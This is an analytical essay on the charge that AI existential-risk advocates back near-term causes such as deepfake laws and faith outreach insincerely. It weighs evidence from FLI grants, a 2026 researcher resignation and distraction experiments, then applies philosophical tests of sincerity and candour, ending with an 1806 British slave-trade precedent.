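# Are existential-risk advocates sincere about near-term AI harms? The charge, the evidence and a fair test

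## The charge and the people it is aimed at

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers and campaigners believe artificial intelligence (AI) poses one, either because people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves or because someone could use such systems to cause a catastrophe. Existential-risk advocates are the people and groups whose main stated concern about AI is this danger. Opponents often call them "doomers".

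Many of these advocates also campaign on near-term harms, meaning harms that AI already causes or could soon cause without superhuman systems. The main issues are autonomous weapons (which choose and attack targets without a human decision), chatbots that endanger children, deepfakes (realistic fake images, voices and video), lost jobs and the spread of data centres. Critics on the American right, and some on the academic left, doubt that the advocates campaign on these issues for the reasons they give.

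The doubt grew out of an older dispute. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, described a divide between researchers who studied problems that society already faced, such as biased algorithms and data privacy, and researchers who studied much more advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. They thought the usual labels were misleading because people who say "near-term" or "long-term" may be referring to how advanced the technology is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are or how extreme they are. A researcher can combine these in many ways, for example by worrying about the long-lasting effects of fairly ordinary software. One person can therefore reasonably work on both kinds of problem, and the fact that a group focused on extinction also campaigns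 on deepfakes is little evidence of its motives.

### Advocates and funders

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit established in 2014, is often a target of the charge. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, which also drew angry replies from researchers who worked on present harms, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary*. Two months later another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement, signed by company heads and academics, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. FLI also works on near-term causes and has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons.

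Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, is a large source of money and staff for work on existential risk. One of its leading donors, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, and gives through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. FLI is a separate organisation but has received money from the movement. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, recommended a $100,000 general-support grant, mainly so that FLI could organise a call for research on risks from advanced AI. Some people in the movement are uneasy about how much of it is now devoted to AI. The essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a growing sense that for the most prominent organisations "making AGI go well is functionally all that matters". An outsider who reads that could reasonably question why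 the same organisations take an interest in child safety.

### Two accusations

The insincerity charge is that existential-risk advocates back near-term causes for reasons they hide. Suppose a campaigner asks parents to support a law on children's chatbots, but her real reason is that the law would create an agency that could one day stop a company from training a superintelligence. If she keeps this from the parents, the charge is true of her.

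The claim that a broad harm agenda is a cover concerns programmes, reports and laws. Such an agenda puts near-term harms and extinction-scale risks under one heading, often "AI safety". It is a cover when three conditions all hold: existential risk is its main aim, its authors hide that aim, and its measures go beyond what the stated harms justify. This claim is separate from the charge that advocates don't care about near-term harms. An official who cares a great deal about deepfakes can still draft a misleading bill, and one who doesn't care can support an open bill, so proving either charge doesn't prove the other.

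Writers on the right tend to treat the two as one. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* makes the claim about cover briefly, complaining that groups led by "doomers" and funded by effective altruists took "nonpartisan and official-sounding names", and gives the Center for AI Safety as an example. The example is weak because, whatever legislators understood by the name, the Center published the statement on extinction and sought as much publicity for it as it could get.

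Critics on the left complain that the wrong people have taken over the language of harm and safety. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that effective altruism was now driving the field's research agenda, "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems, ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'" In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation published by Truthdig, she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced that race to a "constellation of ideologies". Sætra and Danaher (2023) report in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that the linguist Emily Bender called the existential-risk camp "johnny-come-latelys" who were "not natural allies" of people concerned with present harms. Bristow and colleagues add that some researchers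 suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that later invested in the existential-risk camp's concerns or at least professed to share them.

Gebru argues that work done in the name of safety makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, which could be true even if everyone involved meant well. Bender objects that the newcomers passed over years of existing work. Both accuse the advocates of neglecting near-term harms, which is nearly the opposite of the insincerity charge, that they campaign against such harms in bad faith. The charges of neglect and bad faith fit together only if the advocates first dismissed near-term harms and then took up the cause once it proved popular.

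The second half of that story has some support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose employers include the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, argued that communication centred on existential risk has "not produced sustained mobilization", and that public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Advocates who accept that finding have a reason to talk about near-term harms whether or not they care about them. They may also have other reasons, and the advice was public, which would be unusual if the aim were to deceive.

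Bristow and colleagues give, in passing, what seems to me the best explanation of why the suspicion is so hard to dispel.

They observe that the two camps disagree most about how likely AI is to escape human control, and that this disagreement contributes to others, including how willing each side is to assume the other's good faith. A critic who thinks the danger is a fantasy has to explain why intelligent people keep talking about it, and a hidden motive is the easiest explanation to find.

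### The religious grants

The Dossier, an online publication on the American right, made a specific version of this charge in its April 2026 article *The Missionaries of AI Doom*. The article concerns an FLI programme that offered religious organisations grants of $30,000 to $300,000. It describes effective altruists as mostly secular technocrats with little feeling for churches, and asks whether "any of this" is "genuine" or believers are merely a useful audience. It cites a November 2025 letter to Congress in which 43 faith leaders opposed federal pre-emption of state AI laws, and argues that such letters look like grassroots testimony but come from organisations with the same donors and policy targets. It concludes that the funders value the moral credibility of faith groups and hope to "launder their agenda through the pulpit".

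The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* confirms the sums. It gives the same range, with up to $1.5 million in total, and lists 16 winning projects. But FLI was open about extinction. One of the subjects it suggested to applicants, headed "Replacement / Extinction", covers loss of control to AI systems and "even our potential extinction". Other suggested subjects include labour, religious liberty and the protection of young and lonely people from manipulative chatbots. One winning project, for Presbyterian and other Christian clergy, is meant to address impacts "from child safety to existential questions". FLI also barred grantees from spending the money on lobbying or political candidates.

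Most of the meetings that the Dossier recounts are also on FLI's website. Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* lists the Vatican forum of October 2024, where FLI's president Max Tegmark urged the Catholic Church to draw a line against a "digital god AGI", and the May 2025 panel with the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, where Moore's letter on AI to President Trump was launched. The Dossier also mentions a training initiative for pastors and imams backed by FLI money. The organisers stated that support in the headline of their announcement, Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025).

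So the claim about cover fails, at least for the applicants, because the aim was not hidden from them. The Dossier has a stronger case when it calls the programme recruitment. FLI wanted projects that "grow and deepen the movement". It required every applicant to propose red lines for AI, and although each group could choose its own, FLI sent applicants to its own position on AI "to assess alignment". Effective altruism's website also listed the call, as *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects*, under "Building effective altruism" and other headings. FLI's call does not mention effective altruism, so a pastor who read only FLI's page would have learned about the extinction worry but not about that connection.

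One of the winners, based at Wheaton College, is to write a curriculum for pastors on the "spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI", which is entirely a near-term subject. Whether the pastors will know who paid for it depends on the grantee. The Dossier's question is ultimately whether FLI's staff care about religious communities for their own sake, and no grant document can show that.

### Why the accusations multiplied in September 2026

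On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He left two months before his equity was due to vest, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

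Coxon had almost no online following, and his post reached an enormous audience within a day. Critics went looking for the reason. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) collected what they found:

- Three well-known advocates reposted Coxon within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.
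- An officer of Coefficient Giving was the 14th person to repost him.
- In 2022 Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures.

Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that relayed White House adviser David Sacks's case, added that the *Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive about 18 minutes before Coxon posted.

These facts show that Coxon briefed a newspaper in advance and that people who shared his views were quick to help, but not that anyone directed him. Amuse on X concedes that "No document shows" Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports some of these groups, directing a post. Asked on television whether he had worked with third parties, Coxon answered "Not at all". That is slightly at odds with Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, in which he says that he made the decision alone and then sought advice from friends and members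 of the AI safety community, though seeking advice is less than coordination. Even Goertzel (2026), a hostile observer, did not call Coxon a fraud. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, he found Coxon's fear "heartfelt" and objected to the publicity operation he saw around it.

Events the following week widened the accusations to include the two leading AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing AI development through outside evaluators and coordination between companies and states. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. To opponents of regulation, a supposedly independent whistleblower, the nonprofits and the two companies now seemed to want the same rules, which might keep smaller rivals out. A September article in the Dossier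 drew that conclusion, arguing that the "doomers" had posed as "neutral experts" while "quietly advancing a hyper political project". It also reported that Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' request for regulation to a possible "Trojan horse".

The episode is weaker evidence for the insincerity charge than the reaction to it suggests. Coxon said that AI might kill everyone, which is the concern existential-risk advocates are accused of hiding. He did not campaign about deepfakes or children.

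Another Dossier article of the same month concedes that most "doomers" in the field are "genuinely sincere" about their conclusions on AI risk, but disputes their purpose. It argues that they believe only they are responsible stewards of the technology, and that they mean to install a class of permanent gatekeepers. It calls "safety" an "exceptionally elastic label" that can cover both preventing real harms and deciding which opinions an AI model may express. It adds that there is no "secret conspiracy", since the debate is taking place in full view, which is hard to reconcile with the other article's use of "quietly". If the advocates believe what they say and pursue it openly, the remaining complaint is about power, and someone could make it without doubting the advocates' sincerity.

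### The distraction charge

The distraction charge is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms. It concerns effects, so it can be true of entirely honest people and false of liars. Sætra and Danaher list it separately from the charges of strategic manipulation and hype, and that separation is worth keeping.

The charge peaked in 2023. The editors of *Nature* wrote that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a sentence that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in order to answer it. The reasoning is that attention and research money are limited, so worry about extinction leaves less for present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. For example, someone who says that extinction talk distracts by raising investment in AI has to show that investment rose, that extinction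 talk raised it, and that the extra investment kept people from dealing with present harms. The second step is doubtful because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry.

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential threats from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these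 were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be.

As expected, the existential headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge were true of these readers, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes Hoes and Gilardi report. The adjusted P value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

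| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

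The only result in the direction the charge predicts is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, and people in all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

Advocates have sometimes claimed more than this study shows. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes it to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants read a handful of headlines and answered questions immediately afterwards. The study did not measure foundation budgets or parliamentary agendas, and *Anthropomorphism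 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

A forum post from late 2023 tried to answer some of those questions with five strands of evidence. Its author, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk side, considered each strand weak on its own.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, which is not what one would expect if concern about extinction had pushed those issues aside. The British AI Safety Summit that November fitted the charge better, since three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects connected with existential risk. In a rough statistical model of Google searches, interest in existential risk had little detectable effect on most searches about present harms, apart from a moderate fall in those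 about copyright. Critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before. In August 2023, well after the spring's wave of extinction headlines, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias, $1.33 million over three years. A comparison with environmentalism, where concern about climate change might have crowded out concern about air pollution, was inconclusive.

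All of this dates from a year when the subject was new to most politicians. Together with the experiments, it makes it hard to defend the strong form of the distraction charge, which says that every minute spent on extinction is a minute lost to present harms. A weaker form, about particular summits or budgets, could still be true.

### Extinction talk as corporate marketing

A different accusation is that AI companies' executives talk about extinction because it serves the business. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making. Tobacco companies in the 1950s answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies have a better tactic: they answer evidence of present harm by pointing to a far greater harm in the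 future. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, which none of them observed. By September, the President of the European Commission was repeating the language of existential risk and praising voluntary rules that the industry had designed.

The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril attributes documents to the companies that they did not produce. FLI published the moratorium letter, and Musk was one signatory among thousands. The Center for AI Safety published the statement of May 2023, which Kayser-Bril ascribes to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. It is fair to doubt executives who signed and then carried on, but their conduct is no reason to doubt the nonprofits, which had asked the companies to stop. Officials were also considering the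 far future before 2023; Prunkl and Whittlestone had already noted a White House report that discussed "long-term concerns of AGI". Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they had a secret plan. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously and objects to AGI as the sole focus.

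Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long been sympathetic to existential-risk advocates, replied to these theories in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He separates three motives that people attribute to the companies: to make the product sound powerful, to distract from near-term harms, and to win rules that shut out competitors. Against all three, he argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such plots would be remarkably stupid.

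His evidence on the outside experts is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites people who made sacrifices to give their warnings, such as Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause although it could have cost him $2 million in equity. His main example among the leaders is Amodei, who in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, took part in a long recorded discussion of the risks of superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei already feared an arms race and hoped that AI organisations could cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in 2026.

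This refutes the idea that the industry invented the fear to sell software. It is less decisive about how the companies use the fear now. Someone can believe in a danger for thirteen years and still time his warnings and choose his remedies to suit his firm. The Dossier makes roughly that point when it calls Anthropic's position a "commercially useful version" of doom. Alexander's evidence is strongest for people who have no AI product to sell, and they include most of those accused of insincerity.

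## What would make support for a cause insincere

Critics of existential-risk advocates seldom write out their reasoning in full. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. Existential-risk advocates rank extinction above every other harm from AI.
2. They would not back a near-term cause if it did nothing to prevent extinction.
3. They hide this from the people whose support they want.
4. The public should therefore discount their support, and the policy along with it.

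Suppose a group lobbies for a law on deepfakes. The bill would require companies that offer image and video generators to label what their software produces and to take down sexual images of real people on request. It would also create a regulator to enforce these duties. The group's founders fear human extinction more than any other harm from AI, and they have realized that the same regulator could one day supervise far more dangerous systems.

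### From ranking to motive

The founders' ranking does not show that they are indifferent to deepfakes. A fire officer may think tower-block fires are the worst danger in her city and still campaign against chip-pan fires. If she could deal with only one, she would choose tower-block fires, but usually she can deal with both. Someone who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance may rank it first because of its scale, yet regard deepfakes as the more certain problem because they are already harming people.

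Critics can reply that organisations have to choose how to use limited staff and money, and that effective altruists in particular try not to waste either. Suppose the founders of a lobbying group believe that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth more than ending deepfake abuse altogether. They would consider an expensive deepfake campaign a waste if it did nothing about extinction, so if they run one, they probably expect it to help with that. This reply is strongest against organisations that reason strictly in this way and spend heavily, and it has little force against a researcher who takes five minutes to sign an open letter on deepfakes.

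The claim that the founders would not otherwise back the bill is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what they would have done about a bill that created no regulator. The founders may not know either. The philosopher Robert Audi, in *The Place of Religious Argument in a Free and Democratic Society* (1993), allows that most people may be poor judges of which reasons move them. He thinks it is still worth trying to find out, and that opponents can help by asking questions people would not think to ask themselves. Conduct is better evidence than introspection. If the bill's sponsors dropped the regulator, it would count against the critics if the group kept lobbying and for them if it promptly lost interest.

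Even a clear answer would not show insincerity by itself. An actors' union might back the same bill because studios could replace its members with digital copies, and might drop its support if a new draft exempted films. A newspaper publisher might back it because fake clips make readers distrust real ones. Both would be giving the bill instrumental support, meaning that they back it because it would help them get something else they want. People would not call them insincere, because their reasons are well known. The charge against existential-risk advocates therefore depends heavily on the claim that they hide their reasons.

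### What counts as hiding a reason

A person can leave something unsaid without concealing it. In *Judicial Sincerity*, the legal scholar Micah Schwartzman (2008) asks whether judges must believe the reasons they give, and begins by distinguishing sincerity from candour. A person who says something is sincere if and only if she intends to say it and believes it. Candour also requires disclosure, and Schwartzman finds two definitions of candour. On the narrower one, a judge is candid if he gives enough information that he does not knowingly mislead anyone about the decision. On the broader one, he must disclose everything he believes to be relevant.

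Schwartzman's example is a judge who agrees with his two colleagues on the result of a case. He thinks either of two legal reasons would justify it, and he prefers the one that would extend the law in a direction he likes. His colleagues reject that reason, so he bases the opinion on the other and leaves out the one he prefers. He is sincere, because he believes what he wrote. He is also candid in the narrower sense, because he has not misled anyone about the basis of the court's judgment, but he is not candid in the broader sense.

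Few campaigners would pass the broader test, and it is hard to see why they should have to. A lobbyist would not help a committee by listing every consideration that had inclined her towards a bill. The narrower test is a fair minimum, and someone can fail it without saying anything false, as in a story Schwartzman retells about St Athanasius. He was rowing on a river when he met his persecutors, who asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered, "Not far away," and rowed past them.

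A lobbyist's duty may be lighter than a judge's, because lobbyists cannot coerce the people they address. But Zoffoli, in *The role of public reason's principle of sincerity*, lists Schwartzman among several philosophers who have defended some version of the principle of sincerity for political argument between citizens. They start from the idea that people who propose a law owe those who must live under it reasons they could accept, and should offer those reasons in good faith.

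In *Political deception*, Newey suggests that an outsider can tell whether a true answer is meant to mislead by asking what a reasonable and fully informed observer would think the speaker was inviting the hearer to believe. His example comes from the inquiry into the death of David Kelly, a British government weapons adviser. In July 2003 press officers at the Ministry of Defence had a draft answer ready in case a journalist asked whether 10 Downing Street was involved in an announcement about the affair. The answer was that the Ministry had decided to issue a statement. A reasonable person would take that to mean "no", but testimony to the inquiry showed that Downing Street had been involved.

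Suppose a legislator asks the deepfake group's director why she cares about the bill, and she replies that she has spent two years talking to victims. If she talked to them only to build support for a regulator of superintelligent AI, her reply works in the same way as the Ministry's. If nobody asked, and the group names extinction as its main concern in everything it publishes, the legislator has little reason to complain.

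Being open with one audience does not excuse deceiving another, though. Newey's test depends on who is listening and in what circumstances, so a group can be frank with its donors and still mislead a committee. The Future of Life Institute's call for religious projects does well on this test because it mentioned extinction to the applicants themselves.

### Four versions of the group

Belief and disclosure leave out motive, which is what critics mostly have in mind. Audi addresses motive directly, though he was writing about religion. Many political theorists hold that a coercive law lacks legitimacy if it needs a religious rationale. *Religion and Political Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the standard view. Audi's version has two principles. The first is that a citizen should not advocate a law that restricts conduct unless she has, and is willing to offer,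 an adequate secular reason for it. The second is that this reason must be enough to motivate her, which means roughly that she would still act on it if her other reasons disappeared. He offers both as ideals of good citizenship that other considerations can outweigh, and he does not propose limiting anyone's rights.

Audi imagines a group that, for religious reasons, wants the law to require circumcision. The group should not argue from statistics about cervical cancer in the wives of uncircumcised men if those statistics are not what convinces it, because doing so would "cloak the underlying religious motivation". Critics say existential-risk advocates do nearly the same thing with deepfakes.

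The parallel is imperfect, because Audi restrains religious motives partly because people outside the religion may have no way to see their force. The fear that AI will kill everyone is a claim about the world that anyone can dispute with evidence, so an advocate may put it to a legislature without breaking either of Audi's principles. His demand that people be moved by the reasons they offer still applies. An existential-risk advocate who hides her real reason has less excuse than Audi's believer, since hers was admissible all along.

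The table applies these standards to four versions of the deepfake group.

| The group | Believes what it says (Schwartzman's sincerity) | Avoids misleading people about its motives (narrower candour) | Would act on the stated reason alone (Audi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelieves its own claims about deepfakes | No | No | No |
| Believes them, but acts only for another end and keeps quiet about it | Yes | No, if it presents deepfakes as its motive | No |
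| Has mixed motives and talks mainly about deepfakes | Yes | Usually | Yes, if deepfakes alone would move it |
| Has another motive and says so | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

Newey comes close to excusing a group that disbelieves its own claims. Augustine used the term "counter-deception" for leading someone to a true conclusion through a claim the speaker rejects, and Newey considers it too demanding to call this illicit deception. Founders who think deepfakes are harmless but believe the law would be good for the country fit that description. So does nearly every political liar, since few people lie for policies they think are bad. A standard that excuses them all is of no use to a legislator who wanted to know about deepfakes.

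A group can also disbelieve part of its case. Schwartzman first required judges to give at least one reason they thought sufficient. Because this would let a judge hide his real reason among others he did not believe, Schwartzman added that judges may assert only reasons they think sufficient. By the same standard, a group that sincerely worries about faked sexual images is insincere about elections if it also makes a claim about faked election videos that it thinks is exaggerated.

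Schwartzman's and Audi's tests of sincerity give different results for founders who believe everything they say about deepfakes but are campaigning only to get the regulator they want. The founders pass Schwartzman's test because they think their stated reason is enough to justify the decision, but they fail Audi's because that reason would not be enough to make them act.

The conflict is easier to settle by looking at which question the group is answering. If a legislator asks why the country needs the law, the harm that deepfakes cause is an honest answer. If she asks why the group is campaigning for it, the same answer is false. Deepfakes are then a pretext, a stated reason that played no real part in the decision it is offered to justify. These founders sincerely support the law but misrepresent their reasons for campaigning for it, and the insincerity charge alleges this kind of misrepresentation.

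*Why Adequate Secular Motivation Matters*, a critique of Audi (2018), questions whether motive needs a separate test, arguing that the more common demand that citizens have adequate reasons already covers most of Audi's case for requiring the right motive. That seems right when only the merits of the law are in question. But Audi's extra demand is useful when campaigners appeal to their own motives, for instance by presenting themselves as people who care about victims and so deserve a hearing that other lobbyists would not get.

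Neither account treats mixed motives as insincere, so a group can back a cause both for its own sake and because it helps another. Schwartzman sets aside an older ideal, taken from the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, that a sincere person must have no reservations or inner conflict. Audi allows a citizen to have religious reasons alongside her secular ones, to think them more important and even to feel them more strongly. Founders who would lobby for the deepfake law even without the regulator, but who lobby harder because of it, easily pass Audi's test.

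A harder case is a group that would run the campaign for both reasons together but for neither alone. Read literally, Audi's test is too strict for this group to pass, because the stated reason would not have been sufficient by itself. Yet organisations with budgets often decide this way, by adding up everything a project might achieve, and it would be odd to call them all insincere. Audi partly allows for this in a note, where he accepts that a reason may count as sufficient even if it works only against a background of other things, such as a general interest in civic duty. A more sensible test for a campaigning group would be whether deepfakes made a real difference to its choice. If several bills would have created the same regulator, and the group picked the one on deepfakes because of the victims, its concern for them is genuine.

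### Saying so openly

A group that announces its other motive is not hiding anything, but philosophers disagree about whether it may use arguments it does not accept. For example, atheist founders might tell a congregation that making a fake video is a way of bearing false witness. They would believe that making the video is wrong, but not because a commandment forbids it.

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, calls this kind of argument conjecture. Speakers reason from what they take to be other people's basic beliefs, and try to show that those beliefs are compatible with supporting a reasonable view of political justice. Rawls allows this if it is "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must explain their intentions openly and say that they do not assert the premises they argue from. Audi calls a similar practice leveraging by reasons. He thinks speakers are probably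 being manipulative if they believe that the borrowed reason gives no real support to their conclusion, and he also wants them to have a sufficient secular reason of their own.

Rawls's idea of public reason covers judges, officials and candidates for office when they discuss constitutional essentials and basic justice. He leaves the rest of civil society, including lobbyists, free to argue as it likes. But his condition is easy to meet. The atheists can tell the congregation in two sentences that they do not share its faith and what they hope the law will lead to.

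Zoffoli describes a stricter view held by Jonathan Quong, another philosopher in this tradition. On Quong's principle, a person may support a proposal only if he reasonably believes that he is justified in endorsing it, that the person he is addressing is also justified in endorsing it, and that she is justified in accepting the arguments he has given her. An atheist who thinks religion is an irrational illusion cannot believe that his listener is justified in accepting an argument from the Ten Commandments, so Quong would count the argument as insincere, however open the atheist was about his own views. Schwartzman has defended conjecture against this sort of objection. Zoffoli accepts that Quong's principle rules out such arguments, but argues that it is too strict to be a requirement, because anyone who followed it would have to justify laws without relying on any contested account of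 what makes a reason good. He still considers sincerity desirable.

*Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* defends the requirement that officials offer reasons other people can assess. It rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that officials who fail to do this can put matters right by then saying honestly what they believe.

Founders who really think deepfakes are harmful can avoid these problems. They can argue from a harm that they believe in and that anyone can assess, as long as they add that they also want the regulator because they fear something worse. Saying so may lose them allies and will give their opponents something to quote, so a group might be tempted to leave it out.

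### Motive and merit

Even if the critics are right that the founders care only about extinction and have concealed it, the deepfake law would be no better or worse. Who asked for the law does not affect whether labels deter fraud or whether a takedown request works fast enough to help a teenager. Schwartzman quotes the philosopher Martin Golding making this point about judges. Golding says a judge's insincerity would be unfortunate, but "The justifiability of the decision depends on how well the decision is reasoned."

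Schwartzman accepts that a judge can be insincere and still justify his decision, but replies that people are more likely to give good reasons when they believe them, and that if they withhold their actual reasons, public debate tests the wrong ones. This is a real problem in the deepfake case. A committee might spend three days on fake videos and never ask whether the regulator could supervise advanced AI well, even though its supporters wanted it for that purpose. The sensible remedy is to examine the regulator's powers, since voting the law down because of who supports it would not repair the debate.

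*Motive Matters* tests the relation between motive and merit with the example of a man who opposes affirmative action only because he dislikes black people. Reasonable people disagree about affirmative action, so he may have respectable arguments, but he is plainly not a reasonable person engaged in public reasoning. The example is persuasive about the man, but it doesn't weaken his arguments, since someone without his prejudice could make all of them honestly.

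The case is different when the public has to rely on the speaker. Legislators cannot check everything, so they often treat a specialist group's endorsement as evidence that a bill is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the group would also have endorsed a bad bill. Suppose a legislator thinks the bill is as likely to reduce deepfake abuse as not. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

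| Group's interest in the bill | Chance it endorses a bill that works | Chance it endorses a bill that doesn't | Legislator's confidence after the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only deepfakes | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Mixed | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the regulator | 90% | 90% | 50% |

In each row, her new confidence is the chance that the group endorses a working bill, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance that it endorses one that fails. Founders who want the regulator regardless would have endorsed almost anything, so their support leaves her at the 50 per cent she started with. A hidden motive can make an endorsement worthless as evidence, but the endorsement counts against the bill only if the group had some reason to prefer one that fails. Critics who conclude that a law is bad because its supporters have an agenda overlook that condition.

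The same reasoning applies to factual claims. The director's honesty matters a great deal if she reports what forty victims told her in private, but less if she cites a published study, because the legislator can read it.

Knowing a group's motives also helps predict what it will ask for next. Campaigners who want only a deepfake law may stop once it passes, but those who want a regulator for superintelligence will ask for more, and by then the agency enforcing the law will have offices, staff and a budget. A legislator who dislikes that prospect has good reason to ask about it before she votes, even if she likes the bill, and she may decide to write limits on the agency's powers into it. She should ask the same question of a technology company that supports a weak law, since it may be hoping to prevent a stronger one.

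So even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion is only partly right. The public has reason to discount the founders' word and to ask about their plans, but not to discount the law itself.

### The Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806

British opponents of the slave trade once won much of what they wanted through a bill that Parliament considered on other grounds. In 1805 an abolition bill failed for the eleventh time in 15 years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. The long war with France also made the cause look disloyal. HistoryNet quotes an earl who asked what abolition meant "more or less in effect, than liberty and equality", the slogan of the French Revolution.

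The 1806 bill was narrower. It would stop British traders from importing slaves into the territories of foreign powers, and the Attorney-General, Sir Arthur Leary Piggott, introduced it as a government measure. A catalogue record of the Act on Umbra Search, dated 23 May 1806, gives part of the full title, which mentions colonies "surrendered to His Majesty's arms during the present war" and the fitting out of foreign slave ships in British ports. Members could vote for the whole bill without caring about the slaves.

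Accounts differ over the reason its promoters gave. Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* describes the reasoning as purely economic, in that foreign plantations with fewer slaves would compete less with British planters. *Reasons for the success of the abolitionist campaign in 1807*, a school revision page, says they presented it as an anti-French measure. The two arguments are compatible in wartime, since harming French plantations would have served both purposes.

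The revision page also states that abolitionists in Parliament secretly agreed to pretend to ignore the bill. The page is weak evidence on its own, since it dates Napoleon's restoration of slavery to 1804 instead of 1802. UK Parliament's more guarded account is that William Wilberforce and his allies "seemed to pay it little attention" and that the bill passed its early readings without much notice.

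Petley describes how defenders of the slave trade appealed to the navy and national security, and how abolitionists adapted those arguments to their own purposes as war and revolution changed the colonies' circumstances. The abolitionists were, in Audi's phrase, leveraging by reasons. Anstey's *A Re-interpretation of the Abolition of the British Slave Trade, 1806-1807* (1972) disputed Eric Williams's view that abolition was largely the result of economic interest. If Williams was right about most members of Parliament, the stated reasons were their real ones, and only the abolitionists had another purpose.

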